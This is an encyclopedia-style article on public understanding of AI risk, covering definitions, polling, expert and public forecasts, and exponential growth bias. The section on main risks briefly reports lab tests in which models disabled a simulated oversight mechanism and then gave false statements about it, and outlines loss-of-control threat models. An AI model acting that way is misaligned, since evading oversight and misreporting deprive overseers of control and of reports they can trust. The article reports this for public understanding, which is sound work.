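# Public understanding of AI risk and the communication of rapid technological change

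## The technology, the risks and the difficulty of explaining them

Public understanding of AI risk is what people outside the field know and believe about artificial intelligence (AI) and the harm it could do. Psychologists, pollsters and communication researchers study it, as do scientists and campaigners who want the public to hear their warnings. The subject became pressing after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and by July 2026 over a billion people were using conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Morris (2026) observes in *VET*, a framework for sorting public arguments about AI, that most adults have no access to formal teaching on the subject, so much of what they learn comes from news coverage and social media.

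### What today's systems do

Most of the debate concerns general-purpose AI, which can write text and computer code, answer questions, make images and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas older programs did one job each. Developers feed large amounts of text, images and other data to a network of simple connected units, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes mistakes. Nobody writes out the rules the software follows. This matters for safety because, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out, developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour.

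A chatbot answers typed questions, while an AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, with little supervision. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists some of what the strongest systems have done using large amounts of computing power. These systems constructed a proof that a version of the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, moved a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system. Yet their abilities are uneven, which the researchers call "jagged". At the end of 2025, leading systems still made mistakes when counting the objects in a picture. They also produce fluent text more easily than true text, and the United Nations panel warns that users often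 mistake a confident tone for reliability.

Writers use three terms for AI beyond the present level, and they define them differently. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Genewein and colleagues use the median person as their standard, and add that the first AGI would already be superhuman at many tasks, since current models are. Other researchers have tried to quantify AGI by testing models in ten areas of human cognition. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with long-term memory among the weak areas.

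Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The DeepMind report uses a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the philanthropy executive Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 by its effects, as AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. By this definition, AGI need not be transformative. Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI might matter about as much as the internet or the smartphone, and arrive slowly enough for societies to adjust.

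### The main risks

Misuse is the AI risk with the most evidence. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, and both criminals and state-linked groups use it in cyberattacks, though nobody has good figures on how often. The risk that AI will help people make weapons is more speculative. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon, though the tests did not establish that they would.

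Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could affect the tasks of about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. "Affect" includes helping the worker, so these are not forecasts of unemployment. In March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared American workers in the most exposed occupations with workers in occupations that had no measured exposure. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. Hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into exposed occupations had fallen by about 14%, but this result was only just statistically significant and has other possible explanations, such as young people staying in education.

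Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that people cannot regain it, or can do so only by making extreme sacrifices. The usual worry is misalignment, in which a system's behavior conflicts with what its developers or users intended. A system can be misaligned without any malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Such an error is harmless in a game, but it could lead to loss of control if a system is capable enough to evade its overseers, tends to do so, and runs somewhere with the access to cause damage, all at the same time.

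Some elements of this risk have appeared in laboratory tests. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about it. Such tests are artificial, and Bengio and colleagues judged that systems could not yet work independently for long enough to pose the full risk. But their evidence stops in December 2025, and the two-week programming job in the DeepMind list suggests that this judgement is out of date.

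The most extreme risk is human extinction. "Existential risk" here means the risk of extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future, though some writers, including Morris, use the term only for extinction. The most common argument that AI poses such a risk is that people would lose control of a superintelligence with its own goals, because it could defeat their attempts to stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the probability of disaster near 100% if anyone builds such a system. Others think AI will never become that capable, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

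### Three senses of understanding

"Understanding AI risk" can mean knowing what systems can do now, grasping how fast they change, or judging how likely and how bad the outcomes are. A person can understand one of these without the others, though people tend to speak of them as one thing.

At the start of 2025, AI agents could reliably finish only those coding tasks that take a programmer less than ten minutes. Someone who knew this had an accurate picture of what the agents could do, but if they planned a career on the assumption that the limit would hold, the plan was out of date within a year. By then the figure had reached about half an hour, and it has risen a good deal since.

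Someone who correctly predicts how fast a technology will advance can still misjudge its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast the following five years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who disagree with him about most of what comes next, write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that his predictions about the technology were eerily accurate but those about its effects on society were mostly wrong in direction. They say he has conceded this.

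Conversely, a person may hold a defensible view of the long-run danger, such as that extinction is unlikely but worth serious effort to prevent, and also believe that the chatbot on their phone is conscious and has plans. Morris worries about this combination because stories of AI doom portray the technology as extremely effective, and often as having desires, which may lead people to trust present systems too much.

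Morris's scheme comes close to this division. She sorts claims about AI by effectiveness (how well it works), trajectory (how fast it is moving) and valence (whether the speaker thinks it good or bad). But valence is an attitude, while a judgement of outcomes is more exact because it attaches a probability to a harm of a certain size. Two people can dislike AI equally while one fears job losses and the other fears human extinction. These kinds of claim also differ in how researchers can check them. Researchers can test whether a model writes working code, and they can check a forecast of progress after a few years, but they can assess an estimate of the probability of extinction only by the quality of the reasoning behind it.

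### Capability and diffusion

Much confusion about the speed of technological change comes from conflating capability with diffusion. Capability is what a system can do when given a task, while diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use. In the slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path between them into four stages: a method such as a language model, a product built on it such as a code editor, early use by individuals, and the adaptation of organisations, laws and habits. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Products have to be reliable as well as capable, users need time to learn, and firms may have to reorganise, as factories did when they switched to electricity.

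OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, but for nearly a year hardly anyone used them, even though users could select them from a menu. Use jumped when GPT-5 arrived in 2025 with a switch that picked the model automatically.

Anthropic has tried to measure the gap between what AI could do at work and what people use it for. Its researchers took existing ratings of which work tasks a language model could make at least twice as fast, and compared them with the tasks for which people were using Claude at work. In computing and mathematical occupations, a model could speed up 94% of tasks this much according to the ratings, while actual use covered 33%. The ratings reflect the models of early 2023, so they probably understate what is now possible. The usage figure leaves out other companies' products and gives only half weight to uses in which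 AI assists a person instead of doing the task. Legal rules or required human checks can also hold back the use of AI for a task long after the software is ready. For example, a model could speed up the handling of prescription refills, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it.

AI can have a billion weekly users even if many of them use it only occasionally or for simple tasks. According to an early estimate in Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Fortune (2026) reported more recent data that point the same way, from ActivTrak, a firm that sells workplace-monitoring software. Of the 120,620 employees ActivTrak followed until mid-2026, 27% used AI much as they would a search engine, to answer questions and summarise information. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes will notice little when the model behind it becomes able to do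 research mathematics, because the recipes were already good enough.

Experts also misjudge how quickly technology is adopted. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades, and that the reason does not seem to be any identified ability that radiologists have and AI lacks.

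Narayanan and Kapoor generalise from such cases. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers create it, so society has many chances to intervene and need not worry so much about the pace of invention. This is persuasive for job loss but weaker for misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for hospitals and law firms to reorganise. Morris cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company withheld because it could find large numbers of critical security flaws. AI companies can also use their own models for research without waiting for anyone else. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprints a statement in which chief scientists and founders of leading laboratories say their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Unchanged daily life is therefore fair evidence about how widely AI has been adopted, but very poor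 evidence about risks like these.

### Why the risks are hard to explain

AI changes faster than researchers can gather evidence about it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that even specialists' tests go out of date. An explanation that was correct when written may therefore be misleading by the time it reaches a classroom.

The worst outcomes, such as losing control of superintelligent systems, have no precedent, so nobody can consult a record of them as an insurer consults a record of floods.

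Experts disagree about loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will deploy them. A single expert's estimate can also vary. Morris reports that Hinton has given his own probability of catastrophe as 10%, 20% and 50%.

Agreement with whoever is giving a warning is a poor measure of understanding. Expert estimates differ so widely that some of the people giving warnings must be badly wrong, and an audience that follows them will be wrong too. People can also agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence, because they trust the speaker or because a story frightened them. And some people who understand the technology well disagree with the warnings, as Narayanan and Kapoor do in rejecting the prospect of imminent superintelligence.

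In 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement urging the world to make it a priority to reduce the danger of human extinction from AI, as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Morris, some of them may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, while headlines implied that credible authorities thought extinction might be near. A reader who believed the headlines could have agreed with the signatories while misunderstanding what some of them meant. A survey that asked only about worry would not have detected this misunderstanding.

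## What people know and expect of AI

Most polls about AI ask about worry, and Americans report a good deal of it. Every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who are more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, when ChatGPT was still new to most people, and was 52% again in June 2026, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026). Over the same period, the share who are more excited fell from 18% to 9%.

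AI changed enormously between 2023 and 2026, yet the line hardly moved, perhaps partly because the question doesn't measure how worried people are. Someone who was slightly more worried than excited in 2023 and is now badly frightened would pick the same answer both times. Other questions do show a change. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), which draws on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October 2026, reports that more adults worry about AI moving too fast and that young adults are driving a rise in worry about the environment and education.

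Wording affects the size of these results more than their direction. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Max Roser (2026) compared five recent American surveys that used probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random. He left out panels that anyone can join, which can be misleading. One such panel found that 20% of Americans under 30 think the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, the figure was 3%. All five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones. Pew's survey offered a middle answer, which 37% of people chose, and only 9% gave a positive one. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% chose good and 55% chose harm. A journalist could therefore cite a sound survey to report that either a tenth or a third of Americans feel positive about AI.

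Many people also worry about extinction, at least when a pollster brings it up. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Of those asked, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that 73% believe there is a risk. That is probably right, but "could potentially" covers even very small risks. Someone could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned" whether they thought the chance was one in a thousand or one in two, so we can learn very little from the result about how likely Americans think extinction is.

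The pace of development worries people too. The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a random panel on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, while most of the rest were content with the pace. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say development was too quick. *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a similar figure, nearly two-thirds, from Pew's February 2026 survey.

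In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI, 49% of respondents called AI development too fast, 15 points below the 64% in the AP-NORC figures. Most of the apparent rise could come from how the two surveys handled people with no opinion. In the 2023 survey, 19% of respondents said they were uncertain, while almost nobody in the AP-NORC figures is undecided. Leaving out the uncertain group raises the 2023 share to about 60%.

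Calling AI development "too fast" is also a judgement about what is desirable, and people can make it without knowing how fast AI is actually developing. Others think technology is speeding up and don't mind. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that technology speeds up by itself once it gets going, and that "the speed doesn't really bother me" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

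### Why a worried public ranks AI low

AI does much worse on salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public interest in AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that when people ranked problems without prompting, AI came low, behind unemployment, mental health, climate change and war, among others. Yet in various polls, including Seismic's, about 60% say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

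These two results do not conflict, because a person can sincerely fear that AI will escape human control and still not mention it when asked what is wrong with the country. A prompted question names a danger and asks respondents to rate it. They have to think about the danger for only a few seconds, and they can say they are very concerned about AI, then about hospitals, then about the price of food, because rating one highly does not limit how they rate the others. Answers to an unprompted question depend on what comes to mind without help, and in a ranking only one problem can come first.

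An older American survey shows that people can see a substantial chance of harm from AI and still think other risks more likely. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, published the results in 2019, before chatbots were in common use. Respondents estimated the likelihood of several global risks from a list of 15. On average they put the likelihood of harmful consequences from AI at 45%, which tied with harm from synthetic biology for the lowest score on the list. Natural disasters got 69%, cyberattacks 68% and food crises 52%. AI also had the second-lowest score for impact.

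The Seismic ranking may understate how much AI matters to people, because its categories overlap. A worker who expects software to take their job may well name unemployment, and a parent whose teenager confides in a chatbot may name mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves describe worry about AI as interwoven with other grievances. They conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children before extinction, and have tested this proposal with messages. The ranking is also a year and a half old, and by October 2026 Ortutay and Sanders were reporting that AI data centres had become prominent in major American election races.

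Search data are consistent with the ranking, though searches measure curiosity more than how important people consider an issue. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 statement by scientists and executives. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

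Political parties give voters little help in acting on their concern about AI. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Even if people express strong views about AI in polls, the issue will not decide many votes when so many voters see no difference between the parties on it.

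### What people know about present systems

Familiarity with chatbots has grown quickly. Using Pew's figures, Guskin and Schreier (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* that 49% of American adults had used a chatbot by February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 44% of adults had heard a lot about chatbots, up from 28% in August 2024, but only about one in five were highly confident in their ability to use them.

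Familiarity and confidence don't show how much people know about AI. People who have heard a lot about chatbots may have heard a lot of nonsense, and confidence is a self-assessment. A proper test would list tasks, such as finding a security hole or counting the objects in a photograph, and ask people which ones current systems can do, so that their answers could be marked right or wrong. Pew has done something close to this for everyday technology. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 Pew study in which only a small share of Americans could correctly identify where AI was used in ordinary situations.

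That finding complicates a comparison from Pew's later research, which Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, described to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in September 2025. Nearly 80% of AI experts thought that people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or almost constantly, but only 27% of U.S. adults said they did. The experts may be judging everyone by their own habits. Adults may also underreport their use, because someone who scrolls through a feed sorted by an algorithm or reads a summary at the top of a search page is using AI whether they notice or not. Yam thinks people do not always know when they are using it. The survey question cannot distinguish between these explanations.

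It is reasonable to suspect that people who use free or older models have an outdated picture of what AI can do. Half of adults had never used a chatbot by early 2026, so their impressions must come from news, films and other people. Many users treat AI as a search engine, and few looked for OpenAI's "thinking" models in the menu. Someone who gave up on a chatbot in 2023 after catching it inventing a book was right about that system, but it no longer exists. Counts of users do not record which model a person tried, how long ago or for what, so they cannot show how common outdated impressions are. To find out, researchers would have to compare the beliefs of people who use different models and account for the likelihood that those who pay for the newest one were better informed to begin with.

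The public is not generally dismissive of AI. Pew asked whether people make AI out to be a bigger deal than it really is, and Yam told Wiblin that 21% thought so. Another 36% thought the descriptions were about right, and 36% thought people were making too little of it.

### Where experts and the public differ

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), Pew's most detailed comparison of the two groups, draws on surveys of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The public was more likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs (64%, compared with 39% of the experts).

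The experts' answers are not necessarily correct, since predictions about the next 20 years cannot yet be checked. Pew found its experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and 76% of them thought AI would benefit them personally, which is unsurprising given how they earn a living. Pew did not weight the answers because nobody knows the true make-up of the profession, so the figures describe only those who replied. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, so a sample with equal numbers of each would have produced an overall figure near 50% instead of 56%.

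Experts were more pessimistic than the public about jobs for truck drivers, with 62% of experts expecting fewer of them, compared with 33% of the public. Ron Theusch, who drives a truck in Minnesota, agrees with the experts. He told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. The two groups hardly differed on some other risks. Among the public, 66% were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, as were 70% of experts, and majorities of both groups feared that the government would regulate AI too little.

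Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University asked separately whether people think an AI development will happen and whether they think it would be bad, two questions that Pew's surveys tend to combine. They wrote 71 short scenarios, ranging from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated a random 15 for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The 119 academic experts rated the developments as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the 1,110 members of the public did.

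The public was more sceptical than the experts about whether the scenarios would happen, which does not fit well with the common explanation that people fear AI because films have led them to overrate what it can do. The results also make it hard to equate being more informed with being more worried, since laypeople who adopted the experts' views would expect more from AI and fear it less. The overall pattern rests on far more data than the results for single scenarios, which call for some caution because, with 15 ratings per person, each scenario received only about 25 expert judgements.

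### When people expect powerful AI

Public expectations of when advanced AI will arrive vary widely between surveys. The shortest timelines come from the Sentience Institute's 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults. The median respondent expected AGI in 2 years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in 5. Experts at the time expected much later dates. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

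The Sentience Institute deliberately left the terms undefined because it wanted to record what they meant to ordinary people. This makes the median number of years hard to interpret, because it combines answers from people who may have understood the terms differently. In 2023, someone who had just watched ChatGPT write a poem and explain a tax form might reasonably have thought that "artificial general intelligence" was nearly here, while someone else might have had a conscious robot in mind.

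Professional forecasters are also prone to this. The institute points to Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. In late 2023, its users expected a weak form of AGI in October 2026, superintelligence about two years later, and AGI under a stricter definition in August 2032. Taken together, these forecasts put superintelligence about four years before AGI. This order comes from combining separate questions that defined the milestones differently, and no forecaster need have believed it.

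Swedish respondents were at the opposite extreme from the Americans. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take a survey, and 1,026 replied between June and October 2024. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when, choosing from periods that ranged from less than 1 year to more than 20. Most (82.6%) expected major medical breakthroughs, typically within 6 to 10 years, and 40.9% expected a major increase in unemployment. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever reach human level, and they typically placed this more than 20 years away.

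The large gap between this result and the 2 years of the AIMS survey may not reflect a difference between the two nations, because the surveys differed in much else. The Swedish researchers did not use the term AGI, and asked instead about computers or robots that could perform *all* types of jobs as well as humans. That includes plumbing and nursing, and is a far stricter standard than many definitions of AGI. They also let people answer "never" before mentioning any dates. Most respondents did, so the median answer in Sweden was that it will never happen. Asking straight away for a number of years nudges people towards giving one. Neither survey is wrong, but neither gives a number that one could quote as "the public's timeline".

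Another oddity in the Swedish results is that more people expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected human-level AI (28.4%). This is possible, since a superintelligence confined to computers could outwit everyone and still be unable to do manual work. It seems more likely that the description of human-level AI made people think of robots in every workplace, while the description of superintelligence made them think of films. Yam told Wiblin that a notable share of Pew's respondents mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* when asked to describe the risks of AI in their own words.

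Two experiments in the GovAI survey suggest why dates are so unstable. In one, the researchers asked 2,000 Americans whether automation and AI would, on balance, create or destroy jobs, randomly assigning each person a period of 10, 20 or 50 years, or no period. The answers for 10, 20 and 50 years were statistically indistinguishable, and about a quarter of people in every group did not know. Anyone with a definite forecast should expect more change in 50 years than in 10, so most respondents appear to have been reporting a general feeling about automation that did not depend on the date.

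The other experiment varied the name of the technology. Whether people read "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" affected whether they associated it with nine of the ten applications listed. But in a separate question, replacing "AI" with "robots" did not change how strongly people agreed that the technology needs careful management. The wording affected factual beliefs but not attitudes, which is a reason to trust the polls on concern more than the polls on timing.

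### Forecasts that can be scored

A forecast is easier to interpret when it concerns a measurable quantity on a fixed date. Benjamin Todd (2026) used such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* to check who had been right over the previous 18 months. Several come from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. Participants had to estimate the score AI would reach on a particular test by the end of a particular year, rather than say whether AGI was near. Todd compares the results for AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events.

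Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, he finds. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Some of the misses were large:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, more optimistic than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
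| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Average for experts, superforecasters and public: well below Todd's 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
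| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Specialists also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

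Companies train their systems to do well on popular tests, which could make scores rise faster than real ability. This could explain part of the error in the first two rows, but not the error on revenue, which came from customers. The five errors also may not be independent. If AI progress as a whole sped up after 2024, a forecaster who missed this would be too low on every row, and the five misses would amount to a single mistake. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now, which fits the distinction between capability and diffusion.

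Respondents to the AIMS survey expected superintelligence in five years, yet the public's forecasts of AI test scores in LEAP were far too low. The surveys took place about two years apart and reached different people, so perhaps no individual holds both views. But one person could hold both without contradiction. Someone who says "AGI in two years" may just mean that something big is coming, which commits them to very little because almost any event could count for or against it. Forecasting a test score requires an idea of how capable AI is today and how quickly it is improving. The short timelines in the AIMS survey are therefore poor evidence that the public grasps the speed of AI, and the LEAP forecasts are fairly good evidence that it does not.

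Low forecasts can have more than one cause, though. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would continue at the faster rate seen since 2024 or return to the earlier rate, and that his own forecasts often fell halfway between the two. A forecaster who hedges like this may understand exponential growth and still forecast too low if the faster trend continues.

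## Why fast growth is underestimated

Exponential growth bias, which psychologists have long studied, might partly explain why most forecasts of AI progress have been too low. It is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. Because the percentage applies to a larger amount each time, growth that looks slow at first later becomes enormous. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018) gives the example of a disease that starts with one person and doubles every day. It has reached less than 1% of the world's population on day 27 and everyone a week later.

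Nearly all the evidence for the bias comes from savings, debts and epidemics, where people certainly underestimate fast growth. It is much less clear whether the bias also explains what they believe about AI.

### The first experiments

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on the bias. They showed people figures that grew exponentially, such as a pollution index, and asked them to predict later values by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a follow-up by Timmers and Wagenaar two years later, includes a series that illustrates the task. An index starts at 3 in 1971 and rises to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1975. At the same growth rate, it would reach 22,026 in 1980.

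Few people guess anything close to that. Most participants in the 1975 experiment answered as if the growth rate were about a fifth of its actual value, which for this series means a guess of around 400. Those who saw a graph instead of numbers did worse, answering as if the rate were about 4% of its actual value. That would put the guess near 180, barely above the last value they had seen.

Timmers and Wagenaar tested whether people extrapolate better when growth is presented as decline. A rising crime rate, for instance, can be expressed as a falling average time between crimes. They gave 35 Dutch students series that shrank exponentially. The typical student now used more than half of the true rate, and the best quarter were close to correct. A shrinking series leaves less room for large errors because most of the decline has already happened by the time anyone has to extrapolate it, and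 it cannot fall below zero.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls a classic study from some 45 years before COVID-19 flawed. Given the date, this is probably Wagenaar and Sagaria's 1975 experiment. But the evidence for the bias no longer depends on that study, since economists and epidemic researchers have found it with other methods.

### Two formulas

Economists took an interest because the mistake costs people money. Someone who underestimates compound interest will save too little and borrow too much. In 2009 Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman described what such a person expects a sum of money to become:

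PV(1 + i)^((1 − θ)t)

PV is the present value (the starting sum), i is the interest rate per period, and t is the number of periods. Theta (θ) measures the bias. When θ is 0, the formula is ordinary compound interest, and when θ is 1, the person expects no growth. When θ is 0.5, the person expects to have after ten years what they will really have after five. Using American household surveys from 1977 and 1983, Stango and Zinman found that people with more bias had lower net worth and more short-term debt relative to their income.

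Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, pointed out problems with this type of formula. It predicts an error even after a single period, when no interest has yet compounded and there is nothing to get wrong. It also has no setting for what seems to be the commonest mistake, which is to treat compound interest as simple interest, paid on the original sum only. Their own formula mixes the two kinds:

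P[(1 + αi)^t + (1 − α)it]

P, i and t have the same meanings as before. α (alpha) measures accuracy, so unlike θ it is high when the person is right. The person acts as if a share α of the interest were reinvested and the rest were set aside, earning nothing. With α at 1 they get the correct answer, and with α at 0 they calculate simple interest. One dollar at 9% becomes $2.37 after ten years, but someone with an α of 0 expects $1.90.

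Levy and Tasoff then measured α in a representative sample of Americans, whom they paid for accurate answers. Although people took part online and could use a calculator or ask a friend, about a third had an α of 0, the median was 0.53, and 96% were below 1. Neither education, age, nor a graph of $100 growing at the relevant rate made a difference. In a separate laboratory experiment, people's errors cost them an average of $13.94, yet they were willing to pay only $5.76 for the right answer. This last result may matter most for public communication, because people who do not know they are wrong have no reason to look for help.

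### What the bias would do to a forecast of AI

The best-known exponential trend in AI comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers first record how long human experts take on various tasks. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and find the length at which it is 50%. So a 27-hour time horizon does not mean that the model works for 27 hours, or that it can be relied on for every task of that length.

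In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it doubles 3.3 times in a year, which makes it about ten times longer. The table shows what four people would predict if they all started from 27 hours but reasoned differently about the trend.

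| Way of projecting the trend | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| The doubling continues | about 270 hours | about 2,700 hours |
| Levy and Tasoff's formula, with α = 0.5 and one doubling as the period | about 150 hours | about 490 hours |
| Stango and Zinman's formula, with θ = 0.5 | about 86 hours | about 270 hours |
| A straight line through the past year | about 51 hours | about 76 hours |

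The last row assumes that the time horizon was 2.7 hours a year ago, as the trend implies, and adds 24 hours every year. All the figures, including those in the first row, are illustrations rather than forecasts. They show how much people's predictions can differ when they have seen the same data, and how much the gap widens in the second year.

If someone describes the growth as "tenfold a year" instead of "doubling every 3.6 months", one year becomes a single period, and Levy and Tasoff's formula predicts no mistake for the coming year. The size of the bias may therefore depend on how a writer expresses the growth.

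METR's chart has become a standard way to show the public that AI is moving fast. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will be a big deal. But many readers misinterpret it. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as "getting twice as good" about every seven months, METR's estimate of the doubling time in earlier data. The chart measures the length of tasks AI can complete. An accountant who can handle a two-day job is not twice as good as one who can handle a one-day job, and there is no agreed unit for measuring "twice as good".

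Academics make the same mistake. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* extends the seven-month trend and concludes that by 2030 AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, though it adds that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. A reader who believes this figure avoids exponential growth bias but makes a different error.

### Do people make this mistake about AI?

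Nathan Meikle tested the idea in his 2018 doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah, which contains six studies of Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

In September 2017 Meikle asked 213 people when computers or robots would be able to do each of 12 tasks, or whether they already could. He judged that AI had already done four of them: beating a human at matching images, beating a professional at poker, identifying types of cancer in patients and scanning legal documents for errors. The median answer was 2020 for three of these and 2030 for the cancer task. Between 5% and 15% of people, depending on the task, said computers would never be able to do it.

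This is good evidence that people didn't know what AI had already done, but we can learn little from it about how they reason about growth. Someone who hasn't heard that a program won at poker can predict a future date for it without miscalculating anything. Participants might also have interpreted the tasks differently from Meikle, which counted a task as done once a system had performed it. For example, a participant might have thought that "correctly identify types of cancer" meant doing so reliably in ordinary hospitals, which happened later.

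In another study, he asked 455 people to imagine that a bank paid a fixed yearly return on one dollar, and to guess, without calculating, how much they would have after 20 and 40 years. Each person saw one of six rates. At 10% a year, 61% of them guessed too low for year 20. At 50% a year, 97.6% guessed too low for year 20, and everyone did for year 40. The correct answer for 50% over 20 years is $3,325, and a typical guess was about $40. Simple interest would give $11, so most people allowed for some compounding, but far too little.

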